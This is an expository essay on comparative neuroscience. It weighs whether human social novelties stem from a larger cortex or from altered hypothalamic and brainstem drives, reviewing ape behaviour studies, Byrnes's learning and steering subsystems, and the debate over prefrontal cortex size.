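# Whether human social novelty lies in an expanded cortex or in an altered hypothalamus and brainstem

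## The question and the parts of the brain it concerns

Humans live among far more individuals than other apes do, and many of the people they deal with are neither kin nor members of their own band. In *Hunter-Gatherer Inter-Band Interaction Rates*, Hill, Wood and colleagues (2014) asked adults from two hunter-gatherer peoples, the Ache of Paraguay and the Hadza of Tanzania, whether they had ever talked, shared meat or hunted with randomly chosen adults of the same sex from across their tribe's range. From 1,201 such pairs, they estimated that an Ache man watches about 302 different men make tools over his lifetime, and a Hadza man about 395. A male chimpanzee in a typical community of eleven adult males interacts in any way with only about 21 other adult males in his lifetime.

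The estimates come from a simple model in which each pair's yearly chance of meeting stays constant, but the gap is more than tenfold, so even considerable error would not eliminate it. Part of the gap comes from differences in survival rather than in brains. Two hunter-gatherers who reach adulthood together can expect about 27 years in which both are alive, while two male chimpanzees can expect six. Much of the rest comes from visiting between bands, which is a difference in behaviour. Meetings between neighbouring chimpanzee communities are hostile and stressful, according to *Parochial cooperation in wild chimpanzees*, and some end in killing.

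Researchers do not know which changes in the brain made the human way of life possible. One possibility is that the cortex, the folded outer sheet that does much of the brain's learning, grew until it could learn things about other people that no other ape can learn. Another is that the change was in the hypothalamus and brainstem. These deeper regions supply innate drives, which are circuits specified by the genome that make some states rewarding or aversive without prior learning. A third is that both stayed much as they were while the connections between them changed. Some proposals for brain-like artificial general intelligence (AI with the breadth of human ability) rely on the same division between circuits that learn and circuits that steer the learning, so the answer matters to people who hope to build such systems or make them safe.

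### Which social traits are new

Lists of human novelties usually include speech, teaching, norm-following, concern for one's reputation, and cooperation with strangers. Only speech is nearly undisputed as a novelty. No other ape talks, and people who tried to teach chimpanzees to speak got only rough approximations of a few words.

Whether chimpanzees teach depends on what counts as teaching. Musgrave, Morgan and colleagues (2016), in *Tool transfers are a form of teaching among chimpanzees*, used a functional test that does not require intention: the behaviour must occur in front of a learner, leave the teacher worse off, or at least no better off, and help the learner. Their cameras at termite nests in the Republic of Congo recorded 96 transfers of a fishing probe from one chimpanzee to another, mostly from mother to offspring. In the thirty seconds after a transfer, the donor made on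 average 1.8 fewer insertions into the nest and the recipient made 2.8 more. Some mothers split a probe lengthwise and kept half.

The tool transfers meet the functional criteria for teaching, but a young chimpanzee with a tool will fish more than one without, whether or not it is learning anything. The recipient also initiated all 96 transfers. *Savanna chimpanzee tool and fruit transfers facilitate the transmission of technological behaviours* reports the same kind of teaching at a site in Senegal, where the learner also usually initiated the transfer. Ants and meerkats meet the functional criteria too. The better candidate for a human novelty is instruction that the teacher initiates to change what the pupil knows.

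Concern for reputation has firmer experimental support as a human trait. Engelmann, Herrmann and Tomasello (2012), in *Five-Year Olds, but Not Chimpanzees, Attempt to Manage Their Reputations*, left children one sticker short of finishing a sheet, with the missing sticker within reach on a sheet meant for someone else. Children took it in 24% of cases when alone and in 4% when another child was watching. Fourteen chimpanzees could pull a rope that moved food out of a groupmate's reach, and did so in 23% of cases without an observer and in 20% when a high-ranking male was watching. The two tasks match poorly, however. A child who stole gained a sticker, but a chimpanzee who pulled the rope only moved the food to where neither animal could get it, so there was little temptation for an observer to restrain.

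Chimpanzees respond to onlookers. Lin, Muramatsu and Yamamoto (2024), in *Audience presence influences cognitive task performance in chimpanzees*, analysed six years of touch-screen number tasks by six chimpanzees. As the number of experimenters in the room rose, scores fell on the easiest task and improved on the hardest. Arousal and distraction would explain this just as well as a wish to impress. Chimpanzees may also judge others much as people do. Brocard, Berton and colleagues (2025), in *The perception of prosocial agents by chimpanzees and humans*, found no evidence that the two species differed in which actor they chose after watching kind and unkind actors interact. The possible human novelty is therefore the fairly narrow one of caring what others think of oneself.

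Bonobos, which are as closely related to humans as chimpanzees are, cooperate across groups. *Cooperation across social borders in bonobos* (Samuni and Surbeck, 2023) examined grooming, alliances and food sharing in two neighbouring wild groups. Science News' *Bonobos, like humans, cooperate with unrelated members of other groups* reports that over two years, 10% of more than 3,700 grooming interactions crossed the group boundary, as did 15% of the alliances against a third animal and 6% of the food shares. Only 14% of the bonobos that shared food with an outsider got the favour back during the study. Two groups are a small sample. They also met nearly a hundred times, so the animals were hardly strangers, and helping individuals one has never met may still be unique to humans.

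Norms are the most contested item. Fitzpatrick's *Chimpanzee normativity* sets out a case for chimpanzee norms based on several kinds of observation. Hunters in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast reportedly divide monkey meat by each animal's part in the hunt rather than by rank. In Mahale, Tanzania, a young male left his group after others jointly and violently attacked him, apparently because he did not give the grunt of submission to higher-ranking males. Bystanders bark in protest at attacks on infants, and captive chimpanzees look longer at film of infanticide than at film of adults fighting.

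Sceptics reply that an animal can conform to a rule without understanding it. Many also think that norms require shared intentionality, the capacity to form a "we" with joint goals, and that only humans have it. They add that experiments have not found chimpanzees punishing wrongs done to a third party. Fitzpatrick answers that a chimpanzee can represent a norm implicitly, as people often do, and that this representation can lead it to comply without shared intentionality. *In search of animal normativity*, by Westra, Fitzpatrick and colleagues, cites field and captive reports of such punishment in chimpanzees and vervet monkeys. It also notes that theories of human norms differ on whether punishment is central.

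Andrews, Fitzpatrick and Westra (2024), in *Human and nonhuman norms*, try to avoid this problem by first looking for "socially maintained patterns of behavioural conformity within a community" and then asking about the psychology. Even by that permissive standard, they call the animal evidence only suggestive. An immigrant chimpanzee that gives up its old tool material for the less efficient one its new group prefers is certainly conforming, but there is little evidence that the group would treat it worse if it kept using the old material.

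The roots may be older than any of these cases. Van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart (2026) propose in *Social interdependencies* that parents and offspring, and later bonded partners, already expect things of each other and react when the other falls short. Humans, they propose, extended this from pairs to whole groups and expressed it in language. If they are right, only the extension of expectation and resentment to people with whom one has no bond needs a human-specific cause.

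### The regions

The human brain has about 86 billion neurons, against an estimated 28 billion in the chimpanzee's, according to *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?*. The cerebral cortex covers most of the brain's outside, and nearly all of the human cortex is neocortex. *Length of the Neurogenic Period* gives the neocortex a folded surface of 1,600 to 2,000 square centimetres and an average thickness of 2.6 millimetres. The same paper puts it at about 80% of the brain's mass, including the white matter (the nerve fibres) underneath. It has only 16 billion of the neurons, or 19%, according to *The uniqueness of the human brain*, because most of the others are in the cerebellum at the back of the head. The cortex's social functions include face recognition.

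The prefrontal cortex is the part of the cortex behind the forehead. It makes up between a tenth and a third of the cortex, depending on where anatomists draw its rear border. People use areas on its inner surface when they work out what somebody else believes or wants.

Two more structures lie beneath the cortex in each hemisphere. The striatum, very roughly ten cubic centimetres in volume, sits near the middle of the hemisphere and helps an animal learn which actions bring rewards. In people, it responds to praise as well as to money. The amygdala, an almond-shaped structure of one or two cubic centimetres, sits in the temporal lobe, behind the temple. It responds to signs of threat, such as a frightened face.

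The hypothalamus lies at the base of the brain, below the thalamus (the main relay to the cortex) and above the midbrain. It regulates hunger, thirst, temperature, sleep and sex drive. It also makes oxytocin, a hormone that supports the bond between parent and young. *Imaging the Limbic System in Parkinson's Disease* gives its volume as 4 cubic centimetres, while *A high-resolution in vivo magnetic resonance imaging atlas* reports a measured average of 0.83. Most of the difference probably comes from where each team drew the borders, so comparing hypothalamus size between species means little unless the same borders are used for both.

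The brainstem is the stalk that joins the rest of the brain to the spinal cord. It is about as long as a finger, with a volume of some 25 to 30 cubic centimetres, and its top end is the midbrain. The brainstem controls breathing, heartbeat and the muscle patterns of laughing and crying.

### How to tell which branch changed

A difference between humans and chimpanzees shows only that something changed in one of the two lineages after they split, roughly six or seven million years ago, and that could have been the chimpanzee lineage. Adding bonobos helps researchers avoid mistaking a quirk of chimpanzees for a human novelty, but chimpanzees and bonobos share most of their history since the split from humans, so both may have inherited the same change. To find out which lineage changed, researchers add an outgroup, a species whose lineage separated earlier. For apes this is often a macaque,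 a monkey whose ancestors split from ours some 25 to 30 million years ago.

Take an invented measurement, the density of some receptor in the amygdala, in arbitrary units:

| Pattern | Human | Chimpanzee | Bonobo | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human rise | 20 | 11 | 12 | 10 |
| Ape fall | 20 | 11 | 12 | 20 |
| Unsettled | 20 | 16 | 16 | 10 |

Humans exceed chimpanzees by nine units in each of the top two rows. The macaque's value is similar to the apes' in the "human rise" row, so the simplest history is one increase on the human line. In the "ape fall" row, it is similar to the human value, and the simplest history is one decrease in the ancestors of chimpanzees and bonobos, with no change in humans. Humans are also highest in the "unsettled" row, but the apes fall between humans and the macaque, so part of the rise may predate the human line.

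*Single-cell-resolution transcriptome map of human, chimpanzee, bonobo, and macaque brains* (2020) applies this reasoning to gene activity in 33 brain regions, counting a difference as human-specific when the human–macaque gap is at least twice the ape–macaque gap. The "human rise" row meets this cut-off because its gaps are 10 for the human and 1 and 2 for the apes, but the "unsettled" row, with gaps of 10 and 6, does not. This rule gives an average of 712 human-specific differences, compared with 641 for chimpanzees and 640 for bonobos, so the apes have been changing almost as fast.

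The simplest evolutionary history can be wrong, because species may share a trait either by inheriting it from a common ancestor (homology) or by evolving it separately (convergence). *What can we learn from bonobos and bottlenose dolphins* (Samuni, Connor and colleagues, 2026) describes a clear case of convergence. Both species make sacrifices to help unrelated outsiders, though their lineages split long before apes existed. The similarity between bonobos and humans is harder to classify. The common ancestor may have tolerated its neighbours and chimpanzees lost the trait, or bonobos and humans may each have acquired it separately. Since humans' two closest relatives differ, with bonobos tolerant and chimpanzees hostile, it remains unclear whether human tolerance is new.

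Mice are a poor substitute for apes in this work. Their lineage split from ours roughly 90 million years ago, and a difference between humans and mice may have arisen in either lineage at any time since. For example, *Can a few non‐coding mutations make a human brain?* lists the lateral prefrontal cortex, on the outer side of the frontal lobe, among the typical features of primate brains. A researcher who compared only humans with mice could mistake it for a uniquely human feature, even though macaques also have it.

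A human-specific change in the brain is not necessarily a social one. In the *Single-cell-resolution transcriptome map*, the white matter of the cerebellum had the most human-specific differences, with 1,079 genes, and the cerebellum is best known for coordinating movement. Humans also walk upright, throw well and live decades longer than chimpanzees, and any of these might explain a change there. Linking such a change to social life requires separate evidence, such as a finding that damage to the region alters how people treat one another.

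## Learning circuits, steering circuits and what each view predicts

Researchers need an account of which brain regions learn and which supply the drives before they can judge whether a change in the brain altered what humans can learn or what they want. Steven Byrnes, a physicist who now works on AI safety, has proposed one that several neuroscientists have taken up. He developed it while asking how engineers could safely build general AI on the same principles as the human brain. His post *“Learning from scratch” in the brain*, last revised in January 2026, describes the anatomy.

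### Byrnes's two subsystems

A region learns from scratch, in Byrnes's sense, if its outputs at first help the animal no more often than chance would, and become useful only through learning within the animal's lifetime. Examples outside the brain are an untrained neural network and a blank flash drive, which is useless until something is stored on it. Byrnes thinks that more than 90% of the human brain by volume learns from scratch, and he calls that part the learning subsystem. It includes the striatum, the cerebellum and the whole cortex, including the hippocampus (which stores memories of events). It also includes the amygdala, part of which he groups with the cortex and part with the striatum. The cortex and striatum make up about 80% of the brain's volume and the cerebellum about 10%.

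The rest, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, is the steering subsystem. The genome specifies its circuits, so they work from birth. Mice, for example, have a brainstem circuit that detects an expanding dark shape overhead, usually a diving bird, and makes them run. Experience can change steering circuits, but only in narrow ways. When a mouse wins fights, a connection in its hypothalamus strengthens and the mouse becomes more aggressive. Byrnes likens this to a counter. Making the counter bigger would not improve how it counts fights, whereas a learning system generally improves if it has more parts to adjust.

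The mouse processes the same scene in both its visual cortex and its superior colliculus, a visual structure in the midbrain. Byrnes explains this duplication by arguing that if the visual cortex learns from scratch, genes cannot determine in advance which of its neurons will respond to birds, so an innate escape reflex cannot be wired to those neurons. The reflex needs a detector that develops the same way in every mouse, and the superior colliculus provides one. Similarly, no innate circuit can refer directly to ideas such as popularity or debt, because each person's cortex has to learn them first.

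Steering circuits influence the learning subsystem largely through reward. Dopamine carries much of this signal. It is a neuromodulator, a chemical that adjusts how whole populations of neurons respond and learn, and cells in the midbrain release it into the striatum and cortex. Byrnes compares this to a program that can master either chess or Go, depending on which game's wins its programmers reward. In his example, which he calls oversimplified, the human brainstem sends a reward for high social status and the squirrel's sends one for burying nuts in the autumn. He holds that differences in steering are the main reason a human cortex and a squirrel cortex learn such different things. His division therefore leaves open whether human social novelty came from the learning side or the steering side.

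Byrnes holds that every human motive comes directly or indirectly from the steering subsystem, including friendship and the wish for justice. In *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”*, he argues that a reward-driven program such as MuZero, which learns board games, would make random moves forever if its reward were always zero. He adds that researchers have found cell groups in the rodent hypothalamus that control parenting and sociability, as well as groups that control aggression. The MuZero argument shows that a learner of this kind needs some reward, but not that humans have any social drive that chimpanzees lack, since a new motive could develop indirectly from old drives.

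### How this differs from the triune brain

The division resembles an older theory that neuroscientists have abandoned. In the 1960s and 1970s, Paul MacLean and the astronomer Carl Sagan popularised the triune brain, a stack of three layers that supposedly evolved one after another. The first was a "reptilian" layer of brainstem and basal ganglia (which include the striatum), the second was a "limbic" layer of hypothalamus, amygdala and hippocampus, and the third was the neocortex. But the earliest vertebrates, half a billion years ago, already had forerunners of all three.

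Byrnes also separates the hypothalamus from the amygdala and hippocampus, which MacLean had grouped with it, and moves the striatum into the same subsystem as the cortex. In his view, neither subsystem is newer than the other, and both have grown far more elaborate over time. If he is right, the great age of the hypothalamus is no reason to think it stopped changing before humans appeared.

Byrnes credits intelligence mostly to the learning subsystem. The telencephalon, roughly the cortex and striatum, makes up 87% of brain volume in humans, 79% in chimpanzees, 77% in some parrots, 51% in chickens, 45% in crocodiles and 22% in frogs. He concludes that flexible, recognisably intelligent behaviour needs a greatly enlarged learning subsystem.

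The figures support this across vertebrates, but they are much weaker evidence about humans and chimpanzees, whose telencephalon shares differ by only eight percentage points. The human brain is also about three times as large as the chimpanzee's, so everything outside the telencephalon is nearly twice as large in humans, even though its share of the brain is smaller (13% versus 21%). Much of that volume is cerebellum, which Byrnes counts as part of the learning system, so the shares do not show how much the hypothalamus and brainstem grew.

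### Innate structure in the cortex

The main objection to Byrnes is that the cortex is less empty at birth than he claims. Evolutionary psychologists such as Leda Cosmides, John Tooby and Steven Pinker hold that natural selection equipped the mind with specialised modules, many of which would have to be in the cortex. Others compare the newborn cortex to a neural network that evolution has already trained. Some physiological evidence supports this kind of view. In animals that have never opened their eyes, neurons in the visual cortex already respond to lines at particular angles. If the cortex can inherit content, humans might have inherited, for example, a cortical module for tracking what other people believe.

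Byrnes replies that learning from scratch does not mean a blank slate, because the genome can supply the cortex with learning rules, a large-scale wiring plan, and learning rates that differ between areas and ages. He would accept even 50,000 different learning algorithms in 50,000 parts of the cortex. His hypothesis excludes only useful output before any learning, and learning can start before birth. Waves of spontaneous activity cross the retina before the eyes open, giving the visual cortex something to learn from. When researchers block these waves in animals, the visual cortex develops abnormally.

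As evidence that the cortex has little influence at birth, Byrnes also cites a 2023 paper by Blumberg and Adolph, who argue that cortical control of the eyes, face, head and limbs is absent in newborns and emerges slowly over the first year and beyond. He also argues that a genome of less than a gigabyte could hardly specify the connections of each of the roughly 50 billion granule cells, which are tiny neurons in the human cerebellum. If those connections are random at a small scale, the cells that receive their signals can use those signals only by learning. Genetically identical fruit flies do differ in the wiring of their equivalent cells. The case is weaker for the cortex, where small-scale randomness is less well established. Byrnes's confidence rests mostly on the number of facts he has explained by assuming the hypothesis, which is hard for anyone else to check.

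His reply seems adequate as a defence, but it concedes that the line between a wiring plan and innate content is blurry. A plan that sends signals from the centre of the visual field to one patch of cortex may be enough to ensure that nearly everyone develops a face area there. An inherited change in the layout of the human cortex could therefore make people better at learning about one another without a new drive or more cortex. Any hypothesis about a larger learning system should also allow for a differently organised one.

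### Copies and types

Byrnes's division implies that learning and steering circuits are built differently, and there is some evidence for this in mice. Chen and Macosko (2026), in *Cellular Scaling Laws in the Mammalian Brain*, compared the number of neurons in each region of the mouse brain with the number of neuron types. The hypothalamus and brainstem have the most types, even though the cortex and cerebellum have the most neurons.

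Chen and Macosko describe the relation as a power law, *T* = *aN*^*b*, where *T* is the number of types, *N* is the number of neurons and the exponent *b* sets how fast types accumulate. To use illustrative exponents, a region with ten times as many neurons would have about 1.6 times as many types if *b* were 0.2, and about 16 times as many if *b* were 1.2. They place the learning regions below 1 and the steering regions above 1, though they give no values in the text.

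Their explanation is that the cortex can use the same few kinds of cell to learn about faces or music, so it can grow by adding copies. Each innate behaviour, however, needs its own circuitry. To control swallowing, for example, the brainstem must fire dozens of head muscles in sequence while monitoring breathing to keep food out of the airway. Circuits for thirst or shivering have different inputs and outputs, so they need different cells. Chen and Macosko suggest that this is why the cortex could double in size relative to the chimpanzee's in only six million years, since the cells that produce cortical neurons only had to divide more.

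A drive can change without a new cell type if an existing one becomes more active or gains a receptor. So although making more copies of existing cell types is quicker than evolving new ones, this does not necessarily favour a cortical origin for human novelties. Chen and Macosko also note that the midbrain has continued to gain new cell types in recent evolutionary time.

The type counts come from *The molecular cytoarchitecture of the adult mouse brain* (Langlieb, Sachdev and colleagues, 2023). The team measured gene activity in about 4.4 million cell nuclei from 55 mice and sorted them into 4,998 clusters, 97% of them neuronal. The midbrain had the greatest diversity, followed by the hypothalamus and the two lower parts of the brainstem. A second atlas, *A high-resolution transcriptomic and spatial atlas of cell types* (Yao, van Velthoven and colleagues, 2023), found 5,322 clusters with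 a similar distribution. The cortex in the broad sense had 4 to 15 times the volume of other major structures, but only a middling number of clusters.

The basic pattern therefore looks solid, but its size depends on what counts as a type. Langlieb and colleagues kept splitting groups of cells as long as at least three marker genes distinguished the resulting groups. Yao and colleagues warn that some clusters may not be true types. They found that clusters within the hypothalamus and brainstem resemble one another closely, while those within the cortex and cerebellum differ much more. A stricter standard would merge more hypothalamic clusters than cortical ones and narrow the gap. The neuron counts are also rough. In *A Cell Atlas for the Mouse Brain*, Erö, Gewaltig and colleagues (2018) computed them from images of stained tissue because published counts existed for only about 4% of regions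 and often differed by as much as threefold.

A bigger limitation is that the comparison is between regions of a single species. It does not show how the hypothalamus changes when one species evolves into another, which is what matters for human origins. There is little primate data on this. *A marmoset brain cell census reveals regional specialization of cellular identities* covers 18 regions of a small monkey's brain, but only small portions of the hypothalamus and brainstem.

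It is also uncertain whether all these cell types exist to serve drives. In *Can We Explain Thousands of Molecularly Identified Mouse Neuronal Types?*, Puelles and Nieuwenhuys (2024) estimate that the embryo divides the early brain into segments and then into smaller and smaller zones, about 1,250 in all. Each zone would need to produce only four or five types to account for the thousands identified. The estimate is partly extrapolated from the few segments that embryologists have studied closely. It raises the possibility that many types differ because of where they formed rather than what they do, although an explanation of how types arise is compatible with one of why selection kept them.

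Yao and colleagues suggest that the lower parts of the brain, which handle feeding and reproduction, have changed little during evolution because survival depends on them, while the upper parts have diversified faster. Chen and Macosko instead expect selection to keep adding cell types to the lower parts, and mouse data alone cannot show which view is right.

Chen and Macosko credit Byrnes with the idea of the two subsystems and thank him for help with the writing. Their mouse data don't depend on his work, but their interpretation is largely his, so the paper is not independent support for his view.

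### Marblestone's internal teacher

In an essay in *Asterisk*, the neuroscientist Adam Marblestone describes the brain as containing both a learner and a teacher. He had proposed in 2016 that evolution built many specific training signals into the brain, each shaping a different part of the cortex, and he sees Byrnes's steering subsystem as their source. Rewards for survival or reproduction would come too late for the brain to learn from them, so the teacher rewards useful steps along the way, such as play and exploration. These steps differ by species. Human steering circuits direct attention to faces and voices, while a beaver's might reward picking up sticks.

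Marblestone's essay is most helpful in explaining how such a teacher could reward things it cannot recognise. A scientist may feel ashamed after making a mistake in front of a colleague she admires, even though no innate circuit represents "colleague" or "scientist". To explain this, Byrnes proposes circuits he calls Thought Assessors, which he expects to find mainly in the striatum. Each receives signals from many neurons in the learning subsystem and learns to predict one steering response, such as crying or goosebumps. Inputs that improve the prediction grow stronger and the others fade. After enough experience, a learned idea can set off the innate response. Laughter may develop this way. Babies laugh at tickling, which combines mild signs of danger with safety, and adults laugh at jokes and awkward moments that have come to predict the same mixture.

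Marblestone considers the theory far from validated in its details. He finds some encouragement in fruit flies, which have about 20 kinds of dopamine neuron, each sending signals to different compartments of the fly's learning centre. This shows a brain can run many separate training signals at once, but falls far short of showing that humans attach shame to ideas by this mechanism. His proposal to compare the steering circuits of related species with different social instincts is more directly useful here, because comparing humans, chimpanzees and bonobos would test whether human drives have changed.

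### Where a change sits and what it alters

The amygdala and striatum lie beneath the cortex, but on Byrnes's account they learn from scratch rather than supply drives. Writers on human evolution often overlook this distinction and contrast the cortex with "subcortical" structures as though they all supplied drives. If the human amygdala turned out to have more neurons than expected, people might learn more about which individuals to trust or fear, but the extra neurons alone would not mean that people have a new social drive.

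A change in one set of circuits can also take effect in the other. The cells that make dopamine are in the midbrain, but much of their dopamine acts in the striatum. Extra dopamine there could make people learn faster from any reward, or it could make some rewards more attractive, and measuring the amount would not distinguish the two. Conversely, the cortex contains extratelencephalic neurons, whose axons extend beyond the cortex and striatum to deeper targets such as the brainstem. More of these neurons could let a person suppress or produce an innate reaction at will, without changing the reaction itself.

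Three hypotheses about human social novelty follow:

| Hypothesis | Anatomy | Genes | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Larger learning system, old drives | More cortex, or a different layout; hypothalamus and brainstem much like an ape's | Changes in genes that control how many cortical neurons form and how long they take to mature | New social skills come with general gains in learning and depend heavily on experience |
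| Altered drives | New, lost or retuned cell groups in the hypothalamus or brainstem, perhaps with no difference in size | Changes in genes active in those cells, such as genes for hormone receptors | New preferences appear early and vary independently of intelligence |
| Altered links or gains | More or fewer fibres between the cortex, striatum and brainstem, or different amounts of a neuromodulator | Changes in genes that guide axons or help make neuromodulators and their receptors | Old motives in a new balance, such as less fear of strangers, or more deliberate control over innate reactions |

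A change in the strength of one drive, such as the wish for company, belongs in the second row. The third row covers changes in how signals pass between the two subsystems, whatever the signals are about.

Some of these predictions are weaker tests than they look. Byrnes suspects that people with very different social instincts have the same innate circuits set to different strengths. If species differ in the same way, an altered drive might not change the volume or cell types of the hypothalamus, so failing to find an anatomical difference would be only weak evidence against one. Early appearance does not prove that a preference is innate, because, as Byrnes points out, a three-month-old has already had about four million waking seconds in which to learn.

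Byrnes mentions sociopaths he has known who understood ethics perfectly well but were not moved by it. Such cases suggest that ordinary moral behaviour depends on drives as well as understanding. They do not show that these drives are unique to humans, since chimpanzees may have them too.

Both hypotheses can be true, so evidence for a bigger cortex, however strong, would not rule out a change in drives. A larger cortex may send more fibres to the brainstem because it has more output cells, in which case growth in the learning system would also change those links. The strict form of the first hypothesis is the easiest to refute, because it requires human and ape drives to match in every respect that matters for social life. One well-documented human-specific change in a hypothalamic circuit that governs social behaviour would refute it.

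## Whether the human cortex is larger than expected

If humans kept an ape's drives and gained a larger learning system, the human cortex must have grown, and it did. Researchers disagree about whether it grew more than expected for a primate with such a large brain, and whether the prefrontal cortex grew more than the rest of the cortex. They disagree partly because "larger" can refer to four different measurements.

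### Four meanings of "larger"

The plainest measure of cortex size is volume. Donahue, Glasser and colleagues (2018), in *Quantitative assessment of prefrontal cortex in humans relative to nonhuman primates*, measured the volume of the cortex's grey matter, the tissue that holds the neurons' cell bodies, on scans of 60 humans, 29 chimpanzees and 19 macaques. The averages were 512, 134 and 34 cubic centimetres. Human cortex is barely thicker than chimpanzee cortex (2.7 against 2.6 millimetres), so nearly all the difference in volume between the two comes from area. All the chimpanzees were female and half the humans were men, who on average have larger brains than women, but this imbalance could explain only a small part of the fourfold gap.

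Another measurement is a region's share of the whole, which can shrink while its volume grows. The primary visual cortex, where signals from the eyes first reach the cortex, is nearly twice as large in humans as in chimpanzees, but it makes up 2.7% of cortical grey matter in humans and 5.6% in chimpanzees. Researchers don't take this smaller share as evidence that humans see half as well. *What can volumes reveal about human brain evolution?* suggests that for this area, absolute volume may be a better guide to function than relative volume.

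Researchers can also compare a region's size with the size that the trend across other species predicts. Allometry is how a part's size regularly changes with the size of the whole. It usually follows a power law, *y* = *ax*^*b*, the form Chen and Macosko use for cell types. Here *y* is the size of the region and *x* is the size of the cortex or brain. The exponent *b* is the slope of the trend line when both axes are logarithmic. The region's share of the whole stays constant if *b* is 1 and rises as the whole gets bigger if *b* is above 1.

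Suppose that a region has a *b* of 1.2 and fills 3 cubic centimetres of a monkey's 30. Whenever the cortex quadruples, the region grows by a factor of 4^1.2, or about 5.3:

| Species | Cortex (cm³) | Region (cm³) | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monkey | 30 | 3.0 | 10% |
| Ape | 120 | 15.8 | 13% |
| Human | 480 | 83.6 | 17% |

The human region's share is almost three-quarters larger than the monkey's, but the region is exactly on the trend line. If it measured 110 cubic centimetres, it would be about 30% larger than the trend predicts. A region on the line could have grown by the same developmental rules as in other primates, without a genetic change specific to that region.

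The last measurement is the number of neurons. It need not follow volume, because neurons differ in size and spacing.

The human brain as a whole is much larger than allometry predicts for the human body. *Quantitative uniqueness of human brain evolution revealed through phylogenetic comparative analysis* (Miller, Barton and Nunn, 2019) predicted a brain of 438 millilitres for a primate of human body mass, and the figure it used for humans was 1,478 millilitres, or 238% more. A 2009 analysis by other researchers had put the excess at only 10%. Miller and his co-authors object that such analyses ignore the shared ancestry of related species, and that including humans when fitting the line relating brain size to body mass pulls the line towards them.

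Miller and colleagues, however, did not find the human neocortex unusually large relative to the rest of the brain, excluding the cerebellum. They found only one shift in its relative size that affected a whole branch of the primates, in the common ancestor of monkeys, apes and tarsiers. So the parts beneath the human cortex are, together, about as large as expected for a cortex of that size. These parts include the thalamus, striatum and amygdala as well as the hypothalamus and brainstem, so the result doesn't show that every deep structure grew in proportion to the cortex.

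### The dispute over the prefrontal cortex

Neuroscientists have argued most about the prefrontal cortex, partly because damage there can disrupt both planning and social judgement. Semendeferi, Lu and colleagues (2002), in *Humans and great apes share a large frontal cortex*, measured the cortex of the whole frontal lobe. They scanned 15 great apes, four lesser apes, five monkeys and 10 humans, according to Scientific American's *Brain Study Casts Doubt on Theory of How Human Intelligence Evolved*. They found that the human frontal cortex was no larger than they expected for a primate brain of human size.

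But the frontal lobe also contains the areas that control movement. If those areas grew slowly and the prefrontal cortex grew fast, the lobe as a whole could look ordinary. *Evolutionary Specializations of the Human Prefrontal Cortex* reports that humans and great apes have lobes of similar proportions, but that association cortex, which combines information rather than handling a single sense or movement, takes up more of each lobe in humans. Semendeferi's result can therefore be correct even if the human prefrontal cortex is enlarged.

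To measure the prefrontal cortex alone, researchers must choose where it ends at the back. Schoenemann, Sheehan and Glotzer (2005), in *Prefrontal white matter volume is disproportionately larger in humans*, counted as prefrontal everything in front of the forward bend of the corpus callosum, the band of fibres that joins the two hemispheres. They measured this region in scans of 46 brains from 11 primate species. Humans differed most from the other primates in prefrontal white matter, while the relative size of their prefrontal grey matter was not significantly different.

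The callosal border is easy to find on a scan, but it ignores what kind of cortex lies on either side. Donahue and colleagues compared it with two others. Their conservative border takes in frontal areas whose fourth layer contains at least some of the small, densely packed neurons typical of prefrontal cortex. Their liberal border adds neighbouring areas that lack this layer but seem to serve thought more than movement. They drew no liberal border for chimpanzees, because too little is known about what those areas do in chimpanzees. The table gives volumes of grey matter, with the share of all cortical grey matter in brackets:

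| Region (cm³) | Human | Chimpanzee | Macaque |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prefrontal, callosal border | 77.2 (15%) | 18.5 (14%) | 3.3 (10%) |
| Prefrontal, conservative border | 105 (21%) | 23.2 (17%) | 4.4 (13%) |
| Prefrontal, liberal border | 131 (26%) | – | 4.8 (14%) |
| Primary visual cortex | 14.0 | 7.5 | 3.3 |

Humans and chimpanzees hardly differ in prefrontal share with the callosal border. The human share is 1.2 times the chimpanzee's with the conservative border and 1.9 times the macaque's with the liberal one. The callosal border understates the difference because it cuts off more prefrontal cortex in humans than in the other two species. The volumes also support Schoenemann's team. Both teams find little difference in grey matter but a large one in white matter when they use the callosal border. The prefrontal share of white matter is 12% in humans, 7% in chimpanzees and 5% in macaques.

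The ratio of 1.2 is less certain than the 1.9. Donahue and colleagues had to transfer the chimpanzee border from an atlas of tissue sections, and they say the border needs further checking. Their chimpanzee and macaque scans also lost signal in parts of the cortex above the eyes, some of which is prefrontal.

The same scans can make the human prefrontal cortex look smaller or larger than expected, depending on which brain measure it is compared with. This choice matters as much as where the prefrontal border is drawn. When the conservative prefrontal volume is plotted against total cortical grey matter, a line through the macaque and chimpanzee averages alone has a slope of about 1.22 and predicts 119 cubic centimetres of prefrontal grey matter for a human. The measured average is 105, so humans fall short. When primary visual cortex replaces total grey matter, the line predicts only 82,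 and humans exceed the prediction by more than a quarter. Neither result is a real test, because a line always fits two species perfectly.

The published analyses divide in much the same way. *Human frontal lobes are not relatively large* (Barton and Venditti, 2013) reports an analysis of five data sets, using methods that account for shared ancestry, in which human frontal regions were as large as expected relative to other brain structures. Frontal cortex grew quickly during human evolution, but other areas grew with it, and relative frontal size changed faster on some other branches of the primate tree than on ours.

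In *Is the prefrontal cortex especially enlarged in the human brain?*, Passingham and Smaers (2014) used the only two data sets they knew of that gave the total volume of the prefrontal cortex as defined by cell structure. They scaled this volume to the primary visual cortex, and separately to the other non-primary areas that exchange signals with the prefrontal cortex. The human prefrontal cortex was larger than expected even when the trend included great apes. The chimpanzee's was also larger than expected for a monkey with a cortex of the same size.

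Smaers, Gómez-Robles and colleagues (2017), in *Exceptional Evolutionary Expansion of Prefrontal Cortex in Great Apes and Humans*, tried to date the expansion of the prefrontal cortex, and their answer depended on which brain areas they compared it with. Relative to the frontal motor areas, the expansion began in the ancestors of all apes, about 30 to 19 million years ago. Relative to the primary visual cortex, it occurred in the ancestors of great apes and humans. They placed it on the human lineage only relative to other association areas, which is the comparison that matters most for explaining how humans differ from chimpanzees.

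When Smaers and colleagues used the rest of the cortex as the baseline, as their opponents had, the evidence for extra prefrontal grey matter was borderline in one data set (*p* = 0.061) and strong in the other (*p* = 0.007). The stronger result comes from measurements that the anatomist Korbinian Brodmann made more than a century ago. Their plot of his data shows nine species, and the only great apes are humans and chimpanzees.

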